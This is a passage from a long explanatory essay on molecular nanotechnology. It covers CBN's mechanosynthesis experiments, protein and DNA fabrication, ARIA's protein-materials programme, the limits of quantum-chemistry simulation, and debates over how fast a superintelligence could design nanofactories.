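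With yields like these, the team could make at most about five targeted changes in a row. The prepared surface did better because the carbon had almost nowhere else to go. This is a mechanical version of what chemists often do in a flask when they cover the parts of a molecule they don't want to react.

Blue and colleagues then set out to make a tool that would always remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom in the molecule's cage with carbon, which holds the upper pair about 5 percent more strongly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule would have fewer ways to sit on the surface. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and it never left its carbon behind.

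After 163 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 percent (with 95 percent confidence). To show by the same kind of test that the rate was below one in 100 million, the team would need about 300 million consecutive attempts without a failure. At one attempt a minute, this would take about 570 years, so anyone who wants to demonstrate error rates that low will have to run many machines at once or find a convincing way to calculate the rates.

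Work with the redesigned tool also included the first example of repair. When an operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, the researchers found it in the picture and removed it with another tool. They then removed about ten silicon atoms one after another, making an L-shaped pit.

When the team removed single silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind formed a new pair in a different position. A single vacancy switched between several shapes even at 4 kelvin. These are minor examples of the problem Jones had warned about, that small parts might not keep the surfaces their designers gave them. Simulations reproduced the new arrangements, so designers may be able to allow for them, but a plan that only lists which atoms to remove will not always produce the intended shape.

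### What the results settle about positional chemistry

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary in a cryonics newsletter, argues that these experiments support Drexler on the central point of his dispute with Smalley. The newsletter is hardly neutral, since cryonicists hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but its conclusion on this point is sound. The tools hold a reactive fragment firmly enough to aim it and then release it, without water, enzymes or extra fingers, so Smalley's two finger problems are now questions about how to design each tool.

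The results are less clear on his better objection, that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. This was nearly right for the first tool on bare silicon. The team overcame the problem once by preparing the surface and once by redesigning the tool. This suggests that chemists can deal with side reactions case by case, but that they may have to do so for every new reaction.

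The three papers cover removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair. Smalley predicted that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, and so far it is, though it has grown quickly since 2025.

Progress looks better when measured against the Nanofactory Collaboration's series of experiments. On silicon, CBN has removed hydrogen by mechanical force alone, placed carbon pairs, carried out two reactions in a row at one site and repeated the sequence. It has not reported mechanically adding a single hydrogen atom, and it has not built a solid three-dimensional object or one with curved walls. The company's published carbon structures are all chains or separate pairs, without the rings and branches that make diamond stiff.

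### An older method that already makes devices

Electrical removal of hydrogen, called hydrogen depassivation lithography, has a much longer record than CBN's method. Engineers coat silicon with hydrogen, use an STM tip to remove it where they want to add other atoms, and let in a gas such as phosphine, whose molecules stick only to the exposed silicon. Heating then fixes the phosphorus atoms in the crystal. Researchers have used this method to make a transistor based on a single atom, gates for quantum computers, and small arrays that simulate how electrons behave in solids.

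In *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, CBN's own director of engineering, Durand, calls the older method "robust and repeatable". With that method, a single dose of gas can also fill every exposed site at once, while CBN's researchers have to visit each site with a separate tool.

The gas molecules in this method arrive at random angles, so engineers cannot fully control how each one lands. Barrera and colleagues write that precise placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic. Mechanical placement could in principle handle many more kinds of atoms and control their direction, but nobody has yet used it to make a working device.

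The two methods also work well together. The carbon experiments rely on voltage pulses to expose the building sites, partly for speed, since one molecule can expose many sites without being used up. If mechanical placement proves useful for quantum devices, it may attract the paying customers that earlier APM researchers lacked, long before anyone can build a nanofactory.

### Limits, and who has checked the results

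All three papers describe work in an ultra-high vacuum, at less than a trillionth of ordinary air pressure. The carbon experiments took place at about 4 kelvin, which requires liquid helium. The silicon-removing tool also works at 77 kelvin, which is cheaper and easier to maintain. The 2008 atom swaps took place at room temperature, so it may be feasible for this kind of work, but CBN has not reported mechanosynthesis at that temperature.

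Each tool molecule works once. After it gives up its carbon or picks up a hydrogen atom, the researchers leave it in place and move to another. That is fine for an experiment, because the sample has plenty of spares, but the mills in Drexler's factory would have to reload and reuse every tool, and the company has not shown how to do this. The molecules also lie scattered at random, so the operator has to search for a good one before each step.

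Almost everything known about these experiments comes from the people who did them. Blue and colleagues declare patents and a financial interest, and they keep their data private as company property, though academics may request it. They say they used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to simulate reviewers' comments. Apparently, none of the papers had completed peer review by mid-2026. Thanabalasingam (2026), one of the hydrogen paper's lead authors, described it as "submitted for peer review" in *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, the summary of a conference talk. The technology website Future Timeline (2026) noted in June that the carbon paper had not yet been reviewed.

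No other laboratory is known to have repeated the work. An outside group would need the special probe chips, the custom molecules and a suitable microscope, so a quick check is unlikely. Most public comment has come from sympathisers and investors, so the lack of detailed criticism is not very reassuring.

The results are still more believable than a single surprising claim would be, because they come from several related experiments with hundreds of attempts, and the papers include the failures, such as seven hydrogen atoms removed from the wrong place. Other laboratories have also performed similar basic operations for decades. The exact yields and the identity of the more complicated structures are less certain than the claim that the tools work at all.

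The company has continued this work since the three papers. At a Canadian physics congress in June 2026, Rohe (2026) described transferring two larger fragments, carbon pairs carrying one or two hydrogen atoms, to hydrogen-coated silicon. Another talk at the CAP Congress (2026) reported placing the fragment with one hydrogen atom in two stable positions with a chosen orientation. Unlike a bare carbon pair, this fragment has two different ends, so control over which way it points will matter for building anything more complicated than a chain.

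Automation may instead come from AI. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such software could search for good tools, correct for drift and keep a microscope working day and night. But if each operation took one minute, one microscope would complete only about half a million operations a year, the number one of Drexler's arms would perform in half a second.

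## What proteins and DNA show about building with molecules

In 20 minutes, a fast-growing *E. coli*, the common gut bacterium, joins roughly a billion amino acids into proteins and divides in two. A microscope that performs half a million operations a year would need about 2,000 years to perform a billion. Cells are the best evidence that machines can build with molecules quickly and in bulk, and Drexler originally planned to start with the kinds of parts cells use.

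### The proof from living cells

Ribosomes join amino acids into proteins. Each ribosome is about 20 nanometres wide and reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time, with each group of three specifying one of 20 amino acids. In *E. coli*, a ribosome adds up to about 20 amino acids a second, which makes it about 50,000 times slower than the arm in Drexler's factory. The bacterium still grows quickly because it is tiny and has tens of thousands of ribosomes. A ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,500 amino acids, so one ribosome could make the protein for another in a little over six minutes.

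A ribosome inserts the wrong amino acid roughly once every 1,000 to 10,000 additions, so a protein of 300 amino acids has a 3 to 26 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. Cells survive these mistakes because most do little harm and because the cell breaks down and replaces faulty proteins. A self-copying system can evidently tolerate far more errors than Drexler's minimal assembler could.

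Cells copy their DNA far more accurately. In his 1981 paper Drexler cited a rate of one error per 100 billion letters in some organisms, and explained that checking makes such rates possible:

final error rate ≈ raw error rate × share of errors the checks miss

In bacteria, the enzyme that copies DNA picks a wrong letter about once in 100,000. It checks each letter it adds and misses about one mistake in 100, and a separate repair system misses perhaps one in 1,000 of the remaining mistakes. Together, these steps leave about one error in 10 billion letters. A factory could use the same method of repeated checking if it had a quick way to tell good parts from bad ones.

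Cells show that physics permits programmable molecular machines, and that a set of them can copy itself in 20 minutes from simple ingredients. These machines have moving parts. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside cells at up to 200 steps a second.

Cells do not prove that anyone can build machines that are stiff, work in a vacuum or make a wide range of products. A ribosome makes only chains of amino acids. Some of those chains are enzymes that make other things, including the tough polymer in wood. But no known organism makes diamond, let alone diamond machinery.

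Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution had little chance of producing machinery stronger than proteins. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bond between two carbon atoms. This weakness makes proteins easy to evolve, because a small mutation often produces a slightly different protein that still works. Drexler similarly wrote in 1981 that anyone who thinks organisms would already use every useful kind of machinery would also have to conclude that the wheel is impossible or useless.

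This is a good answer to people who treat the absence of diamondoid machines in nature as evidence against them. But it also means cells provide no direct evidence for such machines, so the case for them has to depend on calculations like those in *Nanosystems*.

Cells also offer little help with building the first machine, since every living bacterium grew out of another one. In 2010 Craig Venter's institute announced that it had synthesised a complete bacterial genome, but the researchers had to put it into an existing cell, which already had the machinery to read it.

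### Designing proteins to order

When Drexler proposed starting with proteins, chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold. He replied that an engineer only needs to find enough proteins that work, not understand every one. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10^1300 different sequences. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would still be 10^600 to choose from. If proteins proved unworkable, chemists could look for another kind of chain that folds more predictably.

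Drexler was right about this part of the plan. AI systems can now design proteins that have never existed in nature. In a recent essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that after 40 years of disappointing progress, "this long-standing obstacle has melted away".

That is somewhat too optimistic, because a protein with the right shape may still do its job badly. The Washington Research Foundation (2026) announced a four-year, $7 million grant for enzyme design at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, whose director, David Baker, received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for computational protein design. One goal is software that can reliably predict a protein's properties in real use, which designers evidently don't have yet.

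Interactions between proteins and harder materials are also difficult to predict. Baker and researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reviewed work on designed proteins that guide crystal growth. They found that minor changes to a protein can significantly affect how the material forms, according to EIN Presswire's *Designing Protein-Material Interfaces*.

### DNA structures and artificial machines

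DNA is easier to design with than protein because its letters pair up by simple rules. In a technique called DNA origami, researchers take a single strand about 7,000 letters long and add many short strands. Each short strand sticks to separate parts of the long one and pulls them together, so that the long strand folds into a chosen shape. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) lists boxes, gears and rotors among the results, along with structures that change shape when they meet a particular molecule.

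A typical flat piece of folded DNA has about 200 points where a designer can attach a chosen molecule, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. The points are nearly seven nanometres apart on average, and the area around each one could fit about 700 of the building sites on a diamond surface. The designer can choose which strand a molecule hangs from, but a nanofactory needs much tighter control.

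DNA's great advantage is quantity. A small batch contains about a trillion copies of a structure, which together weigh roughly eight millionths of a gram. CBN's microscopes place carbon far more precisely, but they make one structure at a time. A nanofactory would need both that precision and that quantity, and nobody has combined them.

Chemists have also made a crude artificial version of the ribosome. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track, collects three amino acids in order and joins them. It took hours to make each bond and used up the track as it went. People can therefore build a molecular machine that assembles another molecule in a set sequence, but this one was nowhere near able to copy itself.

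### Getting trillions of proteins to line up

The largest recent investment in building hard materials with proteins comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. On 7 October 2026 it announced £50 million for 11 projects, according to AZoM's *ARIA Backs 11 Projects with £50 m to Use Proteins as Tools* (2026). Four teams will try to make hollow optical fibres, three filters, and four magnets without rare-earth elements.

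The teams start from different proteins. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes some teams that design new proteins and others that use natural silk, the glass-building proteins of sea sponges, or cheap proteins from milk, wool and eggs. A Scottish team wants to use proteins as reusable moulds for glass fibres. Another team, at the University of Edinburgh, will work with proteins that form the outer coat of many bacteria and naturally assemble into flat sheets with regular pores.

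In *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis*, Ivan Jayapurna, who runs the programme, calls the main difficulty the Protein Assembly Problem. AI can design one protein, but nobody can reliably direct trillions of them to form a large, useful solid. Researchers in the 2000s found short protein chains that stick to materials such as zinc sulfide and used them to organise crystals. He writes that the results often had low yields, poor crystals and little order over longer distances.

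Designed proteins usually assemble by drifting until they settle into a low-energy arrangement. In a large structure, many wrong arrangements have nearly the same energy as the right one, and the proteins get stuck in them. Cells avoid this by using energy to check parts repeatedly. Suppose a wrong part passes one check with probability f. If the cell uses energy to make that step irreversible and then checks again independently, the wrong part passes both checks with probability f². An error rate of one in 100 becomes one in 10,000, which is about the best a ribosome achieves.

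Jayapurna suggests using magnetic fields, light, sound or flowing liquid to keep the growing edge of a material in conditions where wrong bonds break more easily than right ones, instead of checking every molecule. It is not yet known whether this would remove enough of the defects, and the filters will be a severe test of it. If the repeating units of a protein sheet are 10 nanometres wide, a square centimetre contains a trillion of them. With one bad unit in a million, that square centimetre would have a million flaws, and some could be holes that let the wrong ions through.

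ARIA's preliminary targets show how far this work is from atomic precision. The minimum targets are a boundary between protein and mineral with less than 10 nanometres of roughness, and a process that succeeds in more than seven of ten runs and makes over a gram of solid or ten metres of fibre a month. The more ambitious roughness target is under one nanometre, which is still about four diamond sites. The thesis sets no target for the share of proteins that end up in the right place, because the programme's planners had not decided how to measure it.

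The programme runs until August 2029, according to ARIA's *Universal Fabricators* funding page, so outsiders will soon be able to see whether proteins can reliably shape hard materials. They will learn much less about nanofactories, because the programme's products are fibres, filters and magnets rather than machines that make other things.

Making and testing protein materials is the slow part at present. In *Universal Fabricators*, a guest essay for the newsletter FreakTakes, Jayapurna estimates that going from a protein sequence to a test of the finished material would "optimistically take months". He wants to cut this to under a week. Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck again, with AI setting the pace. The present evidence favors Jayapurna's view, because AI made protein design much easier several years ago and the materials have not advanced as quickly. But few people were paid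 to make such materials, and a better designer might need fewer tests.

### How stiff the next parts would have to be

Drexler's next step after proteins is a sort of 3D printer that works in liquid and assembles itself from biological molecules. He told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that light would control small motors that move the working head in three directions, about a nanometre at a time. The head would remove a protective chemical group from a chosen site, and a building block drifting in the liquid would attach there, so the head would not have to pick anything up. Engineers already do something similar when they strip hydrogen from silicon and let in a gas.

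He conceded that this printer would be too floppy to position small molecules accurately. The formula for thermal vibration shows how much stiffer its parts would have to be. The table compares solid rods 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide, each fixed at one end, at room temperature. The last column gives the smallest spacing between sites at which the tip would reach the wrong site only once in a billion attempts.

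| Material | Stiffness of the rod (N/m) | Typical error at the tip (nm) | Closest usable spacing (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.36 | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| Silica glass | 8.3 | 0.022 | 0.27 |
| Diamond | 125 | 0.006 | 0.07 |

On a diamond surface, the protein rod would reach the wrong site about one time in four. But it could very reliably place blocks more than a nanometre wide, roughly the size Drexler has in mind. A glass rod would be almost good enough for single diamond sites, and sea sponges use proteins to make glass in cold water. Engineers may therefore not have to go directly from protein to diamond, which supports Drexler's view that the route can go in stages.

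Working arms would be less stiff than these solid rods, especially if they were made of protein, because they would then consist of many separate molecules held together by weak forces. For a glass arm, shape is probably a bigger problem than stiffness. ARIA's minimum target allows roughness of up to 10 nanometres, a third of the rod's width, and a part that uneven could not turn in a close-fitting bearing.

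Glass also has no regular arrangement of atoms, so no two arms would be identical. Only the tool at the end has to be atomically exact, but someone would have to measure where each arm points, which is practical for one microscope but much harder for a trillion arms.

An enzyme avoids most of these problems because it surrounds the molecules it works on. It can be soft overall and still hold them accurately, because its pocket touches them on several sides. The drawback is that each enzyme handles only a narrow range of molecules, whereas an arm could in principle reach many sites with the same tool.

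### Leaving the water

To get from the printer to a diamondoid factory, engineers would have to invent hard parts with smooth, predictable surfaces, and reactions that add small groups to a dense solid one at a time. A dry machine would also need conveyors, a way to line up the molecules they carry, and a sealed chamber.

Drexler would add the conveyors while the machine still sits in liquid. The machinery would then control where a molecule goes, while random motion would still turn it the right way round. In 1981 he noted that some enzymes keep water away from the reaction site, and that a machine could use mechanical force instead of heat to drive a reaction. These examples make a gradual route plausible, though they involve single reactions rather than whole machines.

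CBN's experiments suggest a shortcut, because its researchers placed carbon with a microscope and ordinary synthetic molecules, without first building a protein machine. But the microscope, which acts as the positioning arm, is enormous, so this route still requires shrinking the arm and making many copies of it.

Critics worry most about the middle of the route, where Jones sees a "huge gap". Each new material has to be simple enough for the previous machines to make and good enough to build the next ones. If soft machines can make only rough glass, and machines built from rough glass cannot make anything smoother, progress stops there. No law of physics seems to require this, but neither Drexler nor anyone else has published a complete sequence of materials and reactions that would avoid it.

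Software may help people look for one. Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* describes a free design program, built on a video-game engine and supported by Drexler, that lets users assemble molecular machines on screen and simulate their atoms. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Drexler's Nanotech Software* replies that the field has enough designs but lacks an explanation of why engineered proteins have not taken over other industries. For example, companies still build hydrogen equipment with iridium, a very rare metal, although some enzymes make hydrogen using iron and nickel.

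Part of the explanation is probably that enzymes wear out, and many of those that make hydrogen fail in contact with oxygen, while a chemical plant can use heat, pressure and tough metals. These weaknesses are a reason to want stiffer machines, as Drexler does, but machines built in the early stages would share them and might find few buyers outside medicine.

In his recent essay, Drexler expects the route to require "several additional generations of materials and devices" after engineers learn to build systems of proteins. He also says readers can largely set this technology aside when thinking about AI policy, because he expects AI-driven advances in robotics and automated research to expand production in broadly similar ways without it.

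## How far computation could replace experiment

Drexler expects the speed of design to determine how quickly protein materials advance, while Jayapurna expects the speed of testing to determine it. How soon a nanofactory could follow superintelligence depends largely on a similar question about diamondoid machinery. Yudkowsky's one-week scenario requires a designer that can get molecular machines right with few or no trials. His critics, some of whom do this kind of chemistry professionally, reply that no designer, however intelligent, can skip years of laboratory work.

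In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the resulting equations were too complicated to solve. People disagree about how much of that difficulty a superintelligence could remove.

### What accuracy costs

Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to account for all of them at once, and the work grows exponentially with their number. Chemists therefore use approximations. The fastest ones treat bonds roughly like springs and can handle millions of atoms, but most cannot describe a bond breaking.

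Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the separate electrons with a single cloud of varying density. It would be exact with the right formula, called a functional, for one part of the cloud's energy. Nobody knows that formula, so chemists choose among many approximate ones. The amount of computation grows as the third power of the system's size in standard versions of DFT, and as the seventh power in the most trusted of the more accurate methods.

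Suppose that a calculation on a small molecule takes an hour with either method. Larger systems would then take this long on the same computer:

| Size of the system | Work, third power | Time | Work, seventh power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 8 hours | 128 times | 5 days |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 6 weeks | 10 million times | 1,100 years |
| 100 times | 1 million times | 114 years | 100 trillion times | 11 billion years |

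Faster computers only partly solve this. With a million times more computing power, a chemist could use the third-power method on systems 100 times as large, but the seventh-power method only on systems about seven times as large.

These powers describe particular methods and are not laws of nature. Electrons that are far apart barely affect each other, so programmers can leave out most distant pairs, and the amount of computation then grows more slowly. In their simulations, CBN's researchers use DFT for the few atoms that react and a less demanding method for the rest. A superintelligence would probably find more shortcuts, but it would have to check that each one works for the reaction it is studying.

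How much accuracy a designer needs depends on the temperature. If a calculation gets the energy barrier of a reaction wrong by ΔE, it gets the reaction's speed wrong by a factor of

exp(ΔE / kT)

Chemists usually aim to calculate energies to within one kilocalorie per mole, or 0.043 electronvolts (eV). That is little more than 1 percent of the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms, which is about 3.6 eV. But an error of this size in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted reaction speed wrong by a factor of five at room temperature and by a factor of nearly 700 at 77 kelvin.

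### Learning from millions of calculations

Developers of machine-learned interatomic potentials do most of the DFT computation in advance. They calculate the energies of millions of arrangements of atoms, then train a neural network to predict the energy, and the force on each atom, from the atoms' positions. The prediction for each atom depends mostly on its neighbours, so a system ten times as large takes roughly ten times as much computation. This is the best current evidence that the steep computational demands in the table can be avoided.

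*UMA* (2025) describes a family of such models from Meta. Part of their training data came from a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations covering over 80 elements, though only 75 million of the calculations were ready in time for training. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025), which introduced the collection, reports that the best model's energies differed from DFT's by an average of 1.38 kilocalories per mole, or 0.06 eV. Reacting molecules were among the cases with the largest errors.

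An error of 0.06 eV in a reaction's energy barrier would make its predicted rate wrong by a factor of ten at room temperature. Errors for two similar structures partly cancel when a chemist subtracts one energy from the other. More training data also helps, but only modestly. Models trained on the full collection, which is about 25 times as large, performed 50 to 100 percent better than models trained on a sample of four million calculations.

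A model that reproduced DFT perfectly would also reproduce its errors. The functionals that need less computation often give inaccurate heights for reaction barriers, according to *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), and barriers largely determine which reaction happens. Developers therefore have to choose a functional before training a model. *Accurate and efficient machine learning interatomic potentials for finite temperature modeling* (2025) compared several functionals with a method that needs much more computation, using a standard set of molecular crystals. The best functionals were off by about 4 kilojoules per mole, or 0.04 eV.

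Some developers also compare their models with measurements. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) switches to a functional that agrees better with experiment and checks the new model against the measured formation energies of crystals. It also uses a standard collection of 1,505 calculated energies for molecules, but leaves out 242 of them because the model cannot handle electrically charged structures.

*Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* (Sandberg, Dusson and Lam, October 2026) compared three kinds of learned potential on simple model materials whose energies follow a known formula. The most accurate kind also took a lot of computation to run, so there is still a trade-off between accuracy and speed even among the fast methods.

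Learned potentials should be very useful for designing gears and bearings, where no bonds are supposed to break. They are less reliable for a reactive tool that is being pulled away from a surface, since their training data includes few examples of this kind. A superintelligence could fill this gap by running millions of suitable DFT calculations, but it would still need a way to find out where DFT itself is wrong.

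### Two simulations of the same tool

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked at how much calculation had achieved in diamond mechanosynthesis. The pseudonymous author is a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale. In one study by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a tool tipped with germanium was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. DFT showed that the carbon would bond to the surface easily. But pulling the tool away would take about 5 eV if the carbon stayed behind, and less if it came away with the tool.

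When the researchers simulated the motion, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. This simulation is probably the one described in Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, which used over 100,000 hours of processor time. As titotal remarks, it seems odd that the carbon would always end up in the higher-energy state. Readers of titotal's post suggested that the diamond is stiffer than the tool, so the bonds on the tool's side may break first.

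No experiment settled the question. Moriarty's group was the only experimental team on the project, and it could not get clear enough images of the diamond. Moriarty told titotal that ten months of work had produced "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images. Much of the trouble came from the microscope's tip. On silicon, an experimenter can usually restore a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

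In titotal's view, a theorist would easily miss such a problem, and an outsider could hardly predict it. A superintelligence would presumably know the field as well as any expert. But Moriarty, an expert who had warned years earlier that getting a good tip takes a lot of time and patience, still had to try diamond to learn that it was impractical.

In the post, titotal concludes that advances in theory will not make experiments unnecessary, and that at the current rate of research molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it ever arrives. He calls diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead", which was wrong even in 2023, because CBN was already working in secret on a closely related problem. Three years later the company was placing carbon pairs on silicon with high yields. The 60-year estimate therefore deserves less weight than it seemed to in 2023, but CBN's success took many years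 of laboratory work, as titotal would have expected.

### Bond strengths too close to call

CBN published both its calculated bond strengths and its results, so readers can compare the two. When a tool pulls back from the silicon, the carbon stays behind if its bond to the tool's germanium breaks, and leaves with the tool if its bond to the silicon breaks.

Blue and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.213 eV for the germanium bond and 5.184 eV for the silicon bond. Cowie and colleagues calculated 5.200 and 5.139 eV. The germanium bond is stronger by 0.03 eV in the first paper and 0.06 eV in the second, so the company's two estimates of the difference disagree by about as much as the smaller estimate.

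If only energy mattered, a true difference of 0.03 eV would decide the outcome almost every time at 4 kelvin. Taken at face value, both calculations predict that the carbon will leave with the tool, but on the hydrogen-coated surface it usually stayed behind. Blue and colleagues acknowledge that such a small difference, together with the limits of their model, makes the product hard to predict.

On bare silicon, the tool can also pull out a silicon atom. Three bonds of only 2.2 to 2.6 eV each hold that atom to the crystal. Together they are stronger than the germanium bond, but they can break one at a time. Whether they do depends on how the atoms move during the pull, so bond strengths alone are not enough to predict the outcome. In the company's fuller simulation, which follows the tool as it retracts, the carbon does stay on the hydrogen-coated surface. But Cowie and colleagues published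 that simulation along with the experiment, so the result doesn't show that they could have relied on the simulation beforehand.

The calculated predictions were more accurate when the difference in bond energy was larger. The redesigned tool holds its carbon pair with a bond of 5.488 eV, about 0.3 eV stronger than the silicon bond. It removed silicon every time, as the team had expected, though its shorter legs may have helped.

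A superintelligence could use the same approach to work with imperfect methods, rejecting reactions that are too close to predict reliably and keeping those with a large gap. At room temperature, keeping failures to one in 100 million requires a gap of about 0.48 eV. A designer whose calculations are typically off by 0.06 eV might insist on 0.7 eV to be safe. This is probably the best argument for the strong claim, because it doesn't require solving Dirac's equations exactly.

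The margin has to hold against every wrong reaction, including those the designer has not thought of. Some of CBN's failures on the coated surface remain unexplained, even though the system was simple and the team had studied it closely. A factory would need many more kinds of reaction, and the designer would have to find a wide enough margin for each.

### A founder's objection

In an online discussion of titotal's arguments, the founder of a molecular nanotechnology company wrote that existing programs are nowhere near precise enough to find reliable reactions, and that it is very hard to get experiments to match simulations that take days or weeks to run. The founder said AI could help a lot with designing larger, rigid parts, but that getting the technology started would take years of laboratory work "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine". This testimony is more credible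 because founders usually have reason to make their company's goal sound close.

The founder overstated some of the technical limits. Chemists routinely use seventh-power methods on molecules with a dozen atoms or more, although the founder said that accurate methods can handle nothing bigger than helium. The founder also said that DFT leaves out the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules. Many older functionals do handle it badly, but the best corrected functionals came within 0.04 eV in the 2025 comparison, which used molecular crystals held together largely by such forces.

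The founder's argument about data is stronger. AlphaFold learned from a public archive that now holds hundreds of thousands of protein structures measured in laboratories. Mechanosynthesis has no similar archive. In 2024 Rintamaki counted only a handful of relevant experiments, and CBN's three main papers add fewer than 800 attempts, nearly all with two kinds of tool on one material. Researchers can train a learned potential on any number of DFT calculations, but they need measurements to find out which calculations to trust.

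One critic replied that the weaknesses of today's programs are poor evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Protein folding also looked hopeless by the usual measures of difficulty until AlphaFold found regularities that people had missed. A superintelligence might find similar regularities in chemistry, restrict itself to reactions that are easy to calculate, or ask a laboratory for the few measurements that would help most.

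Another critic imagined 10,000 of the smartest people thinking for a billion years, with a very large but limited amount of computing and essentially no experiments. The critic gave them about a 40 percent chance of designing the technology. The founder gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The comparison is unfair because known laws determine how atoms react, but no known law determines how many fingers a person holds up.

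The critics have the stronger argument about what is possible in principle, since nobody has shown that molecular machines can't be designed by calculation alone. But their most practical suggestion is to ask a laboratory for a few well-chosen measurements, so they concede that some experiments are necessary. As the founder pointed out, hardly any laboratory is equipped to make those measurements, and a new one would need years to prepare the molecules and surfaces.

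### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei listed five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics.

Slow experiments and scarce data seem to be the most important limits on mechanosynthesis research. A microscope takes time to scan, and a chemist takes time to make a new tool molecule. Complexity may matter less than it does in biology, because a few stiff parts in a cold vacuum behave far more simply than a living cell. Human constraints include the small number of suitable laboratories and the secrecy of the company that runs the main one. Physical laws limit what the final machine could do more than they limit the research.

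Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments. He guessed that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, about a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, Freitas's 20-year programme would take two years and titotal's 60 years would take six. Both are much faster than most chemists expect, but much slower than Yudkowsky's week. The factor of ten is only a guess about a different field, and Amodei has a commercial interest in AI.

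### Mathematics and laboratory work in 2026

AI has recently advanced fastest where computers can check the answers. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can verify. The company said the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

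These results give some support to the strong claim, because better mathematics could lead to better approximations in quantum chemistry. But unlike a proof, which a computer can check without an experiment, a predicted reaction may fail because of something the program left out.

Claims about laboratory science are harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. The model may have made a real contribution, but outsiders can't easily separate it from the years of human work.

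Judgement can also be a problem in projects done entirely on a computer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Automated laboratories could remove some of the delays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that their robots made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the robots had discovered no new materials. The robots mixed and heated the powders quickly, but the software often misidentified the products. Mechanosynthesis has a similar weakness, because researchers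 need simulations to interpret their images.

Moriarty once hoped that by 2040 researchers could simply tell a computer to do this sort of work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. The AI system at Oak Ridge that moves single molecules is an early step in that direction.

If such systems worked well, the trials themselves might not take very long. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reaction fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a laboratory needs about 3,000 successes in a row. At ten minutes each, this takes three weeks. Testing 100 different reactions would take almost six years with one microscope, but only about 15 weeks with 20. These figures leave out making the tools and working out why a reaction failed, which have probably taken most of CBN's time so far.

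A reader of titotal's post argued that forecasts should be based on what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not on the present pace of research. The reader put the chance that they would build some kind of very powerful nanofactory at about 50 percent, and the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at about 5 percent. titotal answered that an AI relying on human laboratories would have to work at human speed, and that one using automated laboratories would need people to build them first. The reader thought people could act as the AI's hands and that building such a laboratory might take less than a year, and no more than a few years. Both admitted they were guessing.

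## Designs and prototypes for factories that copy themselves

Forecasts of explosive growth depend on machines that can copy themselves without human help, whether they handle single molecules or work with furnaces and lathes. An automated laboratory that relies on people for repairs and spare parts cannot do this. Engineers have designed several self-copying factories around ordinary equipment and have built a few much simpler prototypes.

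### Von Neumann's machine and its tape

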